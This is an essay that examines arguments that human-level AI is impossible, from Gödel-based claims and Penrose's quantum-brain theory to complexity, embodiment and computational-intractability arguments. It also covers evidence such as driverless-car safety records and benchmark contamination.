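Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could solve, or both.

The argument starts from all the statements of arithmetic that an idealised human mathematician could prove, and assumes that they are all true. If no machine can list exactly these statements, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, the incompleteness theorem applies to it, so some true statement is missing from the list. The negation of that statement is false, so it isn't on the list either, and the idealised mathematician can never prove or disprove the statement.

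Gödel called this disjunction a mathematically established fact. He believed the mind surpasses every machine and human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he didn't think he could prove either claim. Koellner shows the disjunction is a theorem of a formal system called EAT, which combines arithmetic with basic principles about truth and about what an idealised mind can prove. He concedes a lot to Lucas's side in these principles. For example, the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, although most of them have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

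Even so, EAT can't prove that the mind surpasses every machine. The logician William Reinhardt showed that its principles are consistent with the idealised mind being a machine. Timothy Carlson later showed that they are even consistent with the mind knowing that it is a machine, as long as it doesn't know which one. Gödel had seen this possibility, as had the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, who raised it against Lucas in 1967. Koellner suggests that people find Lucas's argument tempting because they see that no one could know of a particular machine "I am that machine", and wrongly conclude that no one is a machine.

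Some critics of the argument also doubt that the mind is a computer. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument gave no support for rejecting it. He endorsed the logician George Boolos's warning that it is far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine. Until someone explains what this means, a theorem about idealised lists of theorems may tell us little about people.

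### Non-computable physics in the brain

Lucas was content for the mind to escape mechanical explanation, but Penrose wants a scientific one, so he concludes that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate. If he is right, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false.

Penrose looks for this process in a gap in quantum theory. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but when someone measures it, only one of the states appears. Penrose thinks that this reduction to a single state is a real physical event, which gravity brings about when the states differ enough in how they arrange matter. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposes that such events happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells that consist of a protein called tubulin. Their theory is known as orchestrated objective reduction. For it to rescue the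 argument about mathematics, at least four things have to be true:

1. Superpositions reduce to single states through a physical process that current theory leaves out.
2. Which state results is non-computable, not just random.
3. Microtubules in the brain keep superpositions going for long enough, and over a wide enough area.
4. The results change the connections between neurons in a way that gives people mathematical understanding.

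Penrose admits that nobody has found the theory that the first two conditions depend on. Other physicists have proposed similar reductions that are purely random, and he describes his own reasons for expecting non-computability as far from conclusive. He expects a single reduction to involve at least thousands of neurons, and he says that how a superposition could extend from one neuron to the next is a fundamental problem.

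He also accepts that it wouldn't be enough for the missing physics to be non-computable. Gödel's reasoning applies equally to imaginary computers that are given correct answers to the halting problem, and to a long series of even more powerful ones, so the missing physics would have to go beyond all of these. Because the argument rules out so many non-computable theories along with the computable ones, it gives physicists little idea of what to look for.

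The physicist Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, challenged the claim that superpositions last long enough. In decoherence, contact with the surroundings destroys the quantum effects of a superposition. Tegmark calculated that decoherence in the brain takes between 10^−20 and 10^−13 seconds, whereas the activity of neurons and microtubules that might matter for thinking takes between 10^−3 and 10^−1 seconds. Even his longest decoherence time is ten billion times shorter than his shortest time for brain activity.

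Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski disputed these numbers in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, they accepted Tegmark's result for whole neurons but not for microtubules. They objected that he had modelled a wave moving along the tube, which isn't the kind of superposition their theory requires. With revised assumptions, they calculated decoherence times in line with what the theory needs. This result leaves the theory viable, but it isn't evidence that such superpositions occur.

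More recent work has tested whether microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, injected rats with a drug that stabilises microtubules before giving them the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took longer to lose the reflex that turns them back onto their feet. Loss of this reflex is a standard sign of unconsciousness. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, reports that another group broadly replicated the effect with other drugs that act on microtubules.

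Researchers have also measured how far packets of energy travel through microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the distance fell from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 with one anaesthetic and to 5.8 with another. Michael Wiest, who also worked on the rat experiment, cites findings of this kind in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), along with what he regards as direct evidence of a large-scale quantum state in the living human brain. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* makes the more modest case that scientists should now measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly. It proposes testing whether ordinary doses of anaesthetics reduce a cooperative form of light emission already observed there.

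The rat experiment is reasonable evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they could do so without any long-lived superposition. The energy packets travel less than the length of one tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, but Penrose needs an effect that spans thousands of neurons. He wrote in 1996 that a laser-like effect in one model of microtubules was a quantum effect but not, as it stood, the kind of coherence his argument requires. None of these experiments tests whether anything in the brain is non-computable, so the case for that still rests on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

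### What AI's mathematical proofs refute

AI systems can now solve some hard new problems in mathematics, which refutes the claim that machines can't find new proofs. Feferman wrote in 1995 that mathematicians arrive at proofs through a combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines can't share the understanding this takes. Someone can still argue that these systems understand nothing, but finding a new proof doesn't require anything that no machine has. Chatbots also now converse as fluently and intelligently as the robot mathematician in Penrose's book, which he doubted a computer-controlled robot could ever do.

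But Lucas and Penrose make a formal claim that no single machine could produce all the truths that people could in principle prove. No finite list of AI successes can refute this, because those truths are endless. They never denied that a machine could prove any particular theorem. A program that worked through every possible proof in a formal system in order would eventually reach each theorem of that system, though it could take an extremely long time.

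For the same reason, the formal claim sets no limit on any finite amount of work. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in an objection that Penrose discusses, points out that everything one person ever does is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose replies that a machine with a stored answer for every possible conversation would need exponentially more memory than a person has. He is right that nobody could build a human-level machine that way, but his reply is about memory, which Gödel's theorem doesn't limit.

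### Whether more time would help

If Lucas were right, waiting wouldn't help an ordinary computer. Gödel's theorem applies even to a machine with unlimited time and memory, so a consistent theorem-proving program written ten thousand years from now would still have a Gödel sentence that it couldn't prove. Faster hardware would only let it prove the same theorems sooner.

If Penrose were right that the brain uses a non-computable process, engineers with ten thousand years to study that process might learn to build devices that use it. Human-level AI would then be delayed rather than impossible.

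Gödel thought that if the mind surpasses every machine, its workings probably can't be reduced to those of the brain. In that case, even complete knowledge of physics might not be enough to build a device with the same ability. But people could still build computers that lack this ability, and a computer could be dangerous even if it can't recognise that its own Gödel sentence is true.

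## Arguments from complex systems and the living body

Gödel's theorem limits what a machine could prove even with unlimited time and memory. Other critics look for the barrier in ordinary life, where people hold conversations and drive through roadworks without having met exactly that situation before. The most ambitious of these critics are Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith, whose objections to Deutsch's argument about simulating the brain come from the same theory. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), argue that people will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. Their argument comes to this:

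1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so their past is a poor guide to what they will do next.
3. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model that predicts such a system well enough for engineers to reproduce its behaviour.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human system in software.
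6. So nobody can build human-level AI on a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they attribute to a complex system. Its parts and boundaries change, its parts play different roles, and all four basic physical forces typically act in it at once. It is non-ergodic, an energy source keeps it from settling into equilibrium, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences at the start can become large ones later. The weather and the stock market are examples.

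### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

In their essay of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith put most of the weight on non-ergodicity. Suppose that X(t) is some quantity that varies over time. The process is ergodic if

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

The left side is the average along a single history of length T, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories of the process. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, or the average along one history never converges. Their example of an ergodic system is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so tracking one molecule for long enough gives the same distribution of positions as recording where all of them are at one moment. This is no longer true if the bottle is heated or shaken.

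They take an example of non-ergodicity from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over both outcomes is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a single player who keeps playing will win about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore

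√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 percent. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. About 86 percent of players lose money, because it takes at least 56 wins to come out ahead. A few enormous winners account for the high average.

The gamble shows that an average over possible outcomes can badly mislead someone who will live through only one of them, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes resist modelling. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble perfectly, and anyone who watched a single player for long enough could work out both multipliers and the odds. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which don't have such regular rules. In that case, the difficulty of modelling those systems comes from rules that change or never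 repeat, and a non-ergodic process need not have such rules.

### When the future differs from the training data

The link to machine learning runs through the way developers train a model. They show it *n* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, and adjust it to reduce its average error,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and ℓ measures how wrong it is. What they want is a low error on cases the model hasn't seen. Statistical theory guarantees roughly this if there are enough examples for the kind of model, and if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. People and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample contained, so a model's success in training guarantees nothing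 about how it will do in use.

Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, describes two real failures of this kind. One system told huskies from wolves with 90 percent accuracy, but its developers discovered that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. The other was a Google model that tracked influenza through people's searches. In 2013 its estimate of flu-related doctor visits was twice that of the US health authorities, probably because it had learned to detect winter as well as flu.

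Some defenders of AI cite the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this doesn't help much, because the theorem shows only that suitable settings for the network exist, and training might never find them. The theorem also assumes there is one fixed function to approximate.

Their own conclusion doesn't follow either. A model without a guarantee may still work. Developers can train it on more varied data, let it keep learning after release, or give it general methods that carry over to new cases. The mathematics of training doesn't settle whether these measures are enough, so that has to be tested by experiment.

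### Brains learn from a limited past too

The argument also seems to rule out human intelligence, since people too face a future that differs from their past. Nobody's childhood contains a fair sample of the situations they will meet at forty, and natural selection could only prepare people for conditions in which their ancestors had lived.

Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a brain isn't a mathematical model and can respond adequately to new situations without preparation. That describes the ability without explaining it. A brain has only its inherited structure, its past and its senses to work with, and a computer with cameras and a memory has resources of the same general kind. So the gap between training and deployment can't be what distinguishes brains from computers. Landgrebe and Smith need the further claim that no obtainable model could reproduce the way a brain closes that gap,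 and the statistics of machine learning don't support that claim.

Simon makes the related point that people don't cope with hurricanes especially well, and that their best tools for doing so are imperfect computer models. If coping with a complex system requires an adequate model of the whole system, people can't do it, and if rough approximations are enough, computers can use them too. Landgrebe and Smith disown the version of the argument that Simon attacks, but anyone who uses changing environments to distinguish people from computers has to choose between these two standards for coping.

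### Whether a machine has to model a brain

I think the weakest premise is the one that human-level AI requires an emulation of the human system.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that AI only needs to simulate what people do, not emulate how they do it. If so, engineers could succeed without ever modelling a brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who pointed out that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. People also differ a good deal in intelligence, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

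Developers built language models, for example, without equations for how a person decides what to say next. They used a general learning procedure and a huge amount of text. Landgrebe and Smith correctly call the result a partial model of a complex system, but it can do far more than produce the "mostly" correct syntax they credit it with. Their book has a section on why conversation machines are doomed to fail, but people now often mistake such machines for humans in short conversations.

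Simon makes a similar distinction using hurricanes. Meteorologists can't model a particular hurricane well enough to predict to the minute when it will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, if it were impossible to copy one person's brain exactly, that would be a problem for anyone who hopes to live on as a computer program, but it wouldn't rule out human-level AI.

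Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on claiming that only a complex system can be intelligent, whether or not it copies a brain. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. Training a neural network is non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach the others, and it can also be chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a computer can only produce output that resembles a complex system's. If the output were similar enough, the difference wouldn't matter for AI risk.

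An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that people often build things they don't understand, and suggests that the argument from complexity may show that alignment is impossible, not that AI is. This goes too far for the same reason the original argument does. People may not need a complete model of a system to make it safe enough. But if nobody can predict what an intelligent system will do, that isn't a reason to stop worrying about building one.

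### Whether approximate models are good enough

In *Why machines do not understand*, an earlier reply to a critic, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) allow that computers can partly emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. This concedes a lot, because weather forecasts are useful. The question is how good a partial emulation has to be.

Rapaport quotes a passage from their book that calls inexact predictions insufficient for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments. He asks whether people in such environments always make exact predictions, and they plainly don't. He adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful, since a creature that attended to everything around it would never manage to act.

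They deny that they demand perfection, and say that nobody knows how to reproduce even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. They also argue that any approximation of a complex system will drift from reality exponentially fast. This is a problem for someone who makes one prediction and then stops looking, but an agent that keeps correcting its errors only has to predict a short way ahead. Weather forecasters feed new observations into their models every few hours, and a driver who has misjudged a cyclist's speed can look again a moment later.

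### Computers without bodies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked AI on different grounds decades earlier, in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI programs then followed explicit rules. As Fjelland explains, Dreyfus argued that much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of small curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it wouldn't help. Experts who try to state the rules they follow usually describe how a less skilled person does the job, so a program built from their descriptions would be less skilled too.

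Dreyfus's objection to the programs of his time was a good one, and Landgrebe and Smith agree. But it doesn't apply to systems that learn from examples. Strong Go players often can't explain why a position is good, but the program AlphaGo learned to judge positions, first from 150,000 human games and then by playing earlier versions of itself. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handles tacit knowledge, but only in the idealised world of a game.

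Dreyfus also thought that computers couldn't become intelligent because they have no body, childhood or culture. Fjelland develops this into an argument about cause and effect. People can learn from data alone that two things go together, but to find out whether one causes the other, they usually have to change something and see what happens. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow suspected the water supply, and the epidemic ended after he sealed off a pump. Fjelland argues that computers can't understand causes because they "are not in the world" and so can't intervene like this.

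He tested the point on Mitsuku, a five-time winner of an annual contest for humanlike chatbots. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook hands with it. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but when he asked why it was dumb, it changed the subject. Current chatbots answer such questions easily, so Mitsuku's failure is no longer evidence of a limit.

The argument about causes is stronger than the example, but it applies only to computers that receive data without acting on the world. A programming agent can delete a line of code, run the program again and see whether the error has gone, which is the kind of test Fjelland describes. A driverless car acts on the physical world every time it brakes. Fjelland might reply that neither has grown up in a culture, but he would then need to show which abilities depend on growing up and why no other kind of training could supply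 them. If a body and a childhood prove necessary, engineers could try to give a robot both.

### Organisms and relevance

A more radical version of the argument makes intelligence depend on being alive. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, start from the difference between small and large worlds. A chess program lives in a small world, where every problem is well defined. An organism lives in a large one, full of ambiguous signals, and has to work out what matters before it can solve anything. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully do this:

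1. In a large world, indefinitely many features might be relevant to a situation, and relevant features have no property in common that would pick them out.
2. An algorithm can only search among options that someone or something has already defined.
3. Choosing those options is itself a problem of relevance. If another algorithm chooses them, it needs its own set of options, and so on without end.
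4. Organisms do work out what is relevant, so they can't be doing it by algorithm alone.

They explain the organism's ability by its need to stay alive. A cell constantly makes and repairs its own parts, and things are good or bad for it depending on whether they help it survive. Even a bacterium that finds food and poison in the same place has something at stake in what it does next. A machine has only the goals people give it, so on this view nothing is relevant to the machine itself.

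But if the regress is a problem for algorithms, something has to stop it for organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues think that evolution and experience stop it by continually adjusting an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities it notices. A machine could also get a rough sense of what matters from training and revise it when things go wrong. It wouldn't need a complete theory of relevance, any more than a bacterium does.

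Jaeger and colleagues also say that algorithms can mimic the process, and that their argument only shows that no algorithm captures all of it. That is enough to support their conclusion about what life and thought are, but not to rule out human-level AI, which only has to judge what matters correctly roughly as often as people do. A self-driving car can brake for a child without caring about its own survival. A machine can also do a great deal of harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, so it isn't reassuring that its goals come from outside.

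### Driverless cars as a test

Driving is a fair test of these arguments, because streets are full of people doing unexpected things. Rapaport reports that Landgrebe and Smith, discussing driverless cars, say people need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof provides, and that such reliability is impossible where complex systems are involved. Rapaport replies that the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

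By that standard the driverless taxi company Waymo is doing well. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, over about 271 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that the cars crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical and warns that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The gap is large, though the exact percentages could well change.

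The cars have also failed in the way Landgrebe and Smith would expect. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways after several drove into active construction zones, and called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt in California that year.

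Roadworks change from day to day, and most human drivers get through a layout of cones they have never seen before. The cars' low crash rate doesn't mean that they can handle everything a person can, because an average over millions of ordinary miles can hide serious weaknesses in rare situations. But the record does refute the idea that a machine without an exact model of its surroundings must do worse than people in an open environment. The argument from complexity doesn't show that engineers can't fix the particular failures that remain.

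### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith think much of the other evidence for AI's abilities is unreliable because it comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The main problem is contamination. Models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and answers. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the test. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination works consistently.

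Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in published software. Leading models were scoring near 80 percent on a human-checked version when OpenAI stopped reporting the results in February 2026, after the audit that found flawed problems and leaked answers. A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that isn't publicly available. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23 percent, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith note that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only some of the difference.

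Rankings based on people's preferences have a different weakness. On Chatbot Arena, users pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

These are sound reasons to distrust a high score, but they don't show that human-level AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith admit this, and they also accept that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more slowly.

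Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. Unsolved mathematical problems already provide such a test, because their answers can't be in the training data, and AI systems have solved some of them. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics follows fixed rules, unlike daily life, but that would narrow their prediction. In software, which is closer to ordinary work, they blame AI-written code for high maintenance costs and system failures, but add in a footnote that the same tools are very effective when people review the output carefully. So far the evidence suggests that these systems are powerful but unreliable, which is compatible with their being at an early stage.

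### Ten thousand years of new mathematics

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. They say that overcoming the barrier to such AI would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will ever come. Smith said "We are not holding our breath" in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022).

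Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, although their descendants invented it. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did so about 350 years ago, and ten thousand years is nearly thirty times as long. Rapaport also distinguishes between there being no known way to model complex systems and there being no possible way. Landgrebe and Smith tend to conflate the two, and their evidence supports only the first. They have no law about models of the brain comparable to the law of physics that rules out perpetual motion machines, and no proof comparable to Turing's that no program can solve the halting problem.

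Some limits on prediction would probably remain however much mathematics advances. Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every two days. Measurements ten times as precise would extend the forecast by less than a week, and measurements a thousand times as precise would extend it by only about twenty days. If brains are chaotic in this way, nobody will ever predict in detail what a particular person will be doing next year. But human-level AI doesn't require such a prediction, so a permanent limit on it wouldn't rule out human-level AI.

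Jaeger and colleagues think the problem is formal description itself, so more mathematics wouldn't answer them. Engineers could avoid their objection by building something alive. Simon mentions neural organoids, small assemblies of living brain cells that people can already program to some extent. If intelligence requires a body that maintains itself, ten thousand years is a long time to learn how to make one.

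## Arguments that building human-level AI is computationally intractable

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could ever obtain the right model of the mind. Other critics accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so some program could do it, but argue that finding that program would take more time and data than anyone will ever have. This is a promising way to argue that human-level AI is permanently infeasible, because computer scientists can sometimes prove that no method, even one nobody has invented yet, can solve a problem efficiently.

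### Uncomputable problems and intractable ones

No program can solve the halting problem for every input, however much computing power it has. Some other problems can be solved by a program that always gets the right answer but takes too long to be practical. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*³. A method that needs 2^*n* steps soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a phone can do in a moment, but 2^100 is about 10^30 steps, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years.

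The best-known hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to find out whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a given list. Checking one setting is easy, but there are 2^*n* settings. SAT is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most theoretical computer scientists believe no such method exists.

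NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. It rules out a method that is fast on every input, but many inputs may be easy. For example, a simple method quickly solves any SAT problem in which each condition involves only two variables. According to *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on cryptography, limits such as the halting problem also rule out guarantees that cover all inputs, not success on individual ones.

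Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a neural network with only two hidden units and one output can fit a set of examples perfectly. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, the theorem doesn't imply that training is hard in every practical case. Engineers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because they don't usually need a perfect fit and their examples aren't the hardest possible ones.

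### The Ingenia theorem

The most serious attempt to prove that human-level AI is intractable comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution *D* of human behaviour. Each sample consists of a situation *s*, coded as a string of *n* zeros and ones, and something a person did in that situation. Write *B* for the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ for those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, whose algorithm *A* satisfies

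Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The algorithm has to beat chance by only ε(*n*), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Ingenia also needs only an equally small probability of finding such an algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

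Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, that Ingenia can use any method, including ones from the future, and that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the problem is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have none of these advantages.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the samples are strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, since the two cases are so different, but it is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues take this from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. They then argue as follows:

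1. Suppose some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run M on samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably find one that clearly beats chance. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. So the best score reveals which case holds.
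5. All of this takes polynomial time, so it is a fast method for an NP-hard problem.
6. No such method exists, so M doesn't exist either.

The last step depends on the widely held belief that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly, even by methods that use random choices. Few critics would object to this assumption.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one mental capacity at a time. If building and combining the parts were tractable, building the whole would be too, which the theorem rules out.

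### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof fails at its second step, where *D* changes meaning. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can generate. A method that learned human behaviour might be useless for Perfect-vs-Chance, where the labels need not have anything to do with people. For the proof to work, M must be able to learn from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can do that.

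Some distributions are easy to construct but hard for any learner to predict. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a game in which one player secretly writes down a random circuit and the other sees only samples of its inputs and outputs. Under standard assumptions, the second player has no fast way to predict the circuit's next output. But nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is like the output of a random circuit.

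Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out things machines can already do, which is a decisive objection to the proof as it stands. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of pictures. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. It would even show that machines can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

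The distribution isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate it. Van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy replies that it is far too weak, because it still allows distributions in which people utter gibberish as often as sentences.

Someone could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, but that would require a precise mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Another option is to find some part of that behaviour that is hard to learn. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no learner could predict the coded text without the secret key. Guerzhoy doubts that this failure is interesting, because other people can't predict the coded text either, so it doesn't show that a machine falls short of a human.

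Any repair to the argument would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method better at some problems than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet have a built-in assumption that the same pattern can appear in different parts of a picture, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that people might never find a suitable bias for human-level AI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

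Children are a reason to think that a suitable bias exists. A child sees a limited, messy sample of what people do, and within twenty years behaves like a person in nearly every situation. So learning human behaviour is tractable for at least one kind of learner. But children start with brains that evolution has shaped. Engineers may find it very hard to give a machine an equally good start, and the Ingenia theorem doesn't measure how hard that is.

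The theorem's standard of success is so low that existing chatbots seem to meet it, though van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems don't. Failing to meet it would mean doing no more than negligibly better than chance, but a chatbot's reply to a question is usually sensible, whereas a random string of characters almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about how the difficulty grows with *n*, and that success won't carry over to more complex situations. But a result about growth doesn't settle what happens at any particular size. A person takes in only a finite amount in a lifetime, so human-level AI only has to work up to some finite size, and the theorem gives no reason to think that today's systems are close to their limit.

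Van Rooij and colleagues argue more convincingly against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, because nobody has a method that provably finds it in a reasonable time. But engineers often succeed without such a proof, as they did with ImageNet.

### No free lunch

Other writers attack the idea of *general* intelligence. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

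For example, there are eight strings of three bits, and 2^8 = 256 ways to label all eight yes or no. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels for seven strings and has to guess the eighth. Two of the 256 labellings fit what it has seen, one with a yes for the last string and one with a no. If all labellings are equally likely, the seven known labels don't help the learner guess the eighth, and no method can do better than a coin flip.

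So no learner, human or machine, can be good at learning everything. People still manage well enough because the world has regularities, and a machine that relied on the same regularities could match people without being good at the rest of the 256 labellings.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Schlereth's papers

In 2025 Max Schlereth published a series of papers arguing that no algorithm can have general intelligence. The third paper uses Kolmogorov complexity. For a fixed programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string can print it.

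*On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) proves with only a counting argument that most strings are nearly incompressible. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−*c*) programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 2^*c* of the strings can be shortened by more than *c* bits. When *c* is 10, that is less than one in a thousand.

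*K* is also uncomputable. If a program could compute it, someone could write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would also be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, which Schlereth posted online as ICBTheory, concludes that "most real-world problems are fundamentally incompressible". The mathematics doesn't support this, because it is about strings chosen at random, and real-world problems don't arise that way. Ordinary software can shrink an English book to less than half its size. According to mita's *AGI is Impossible*, Schlereth's own definition of general intelligence only requires an agent to act flexibly and competently in a wide range of human-like situations, so it doesn't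 matter whether most strings can be compressed. People couldn't solve a truly incompressible problem either, unless they have some ability that no algorithm has, which Lucas and Penrose failed to establish.

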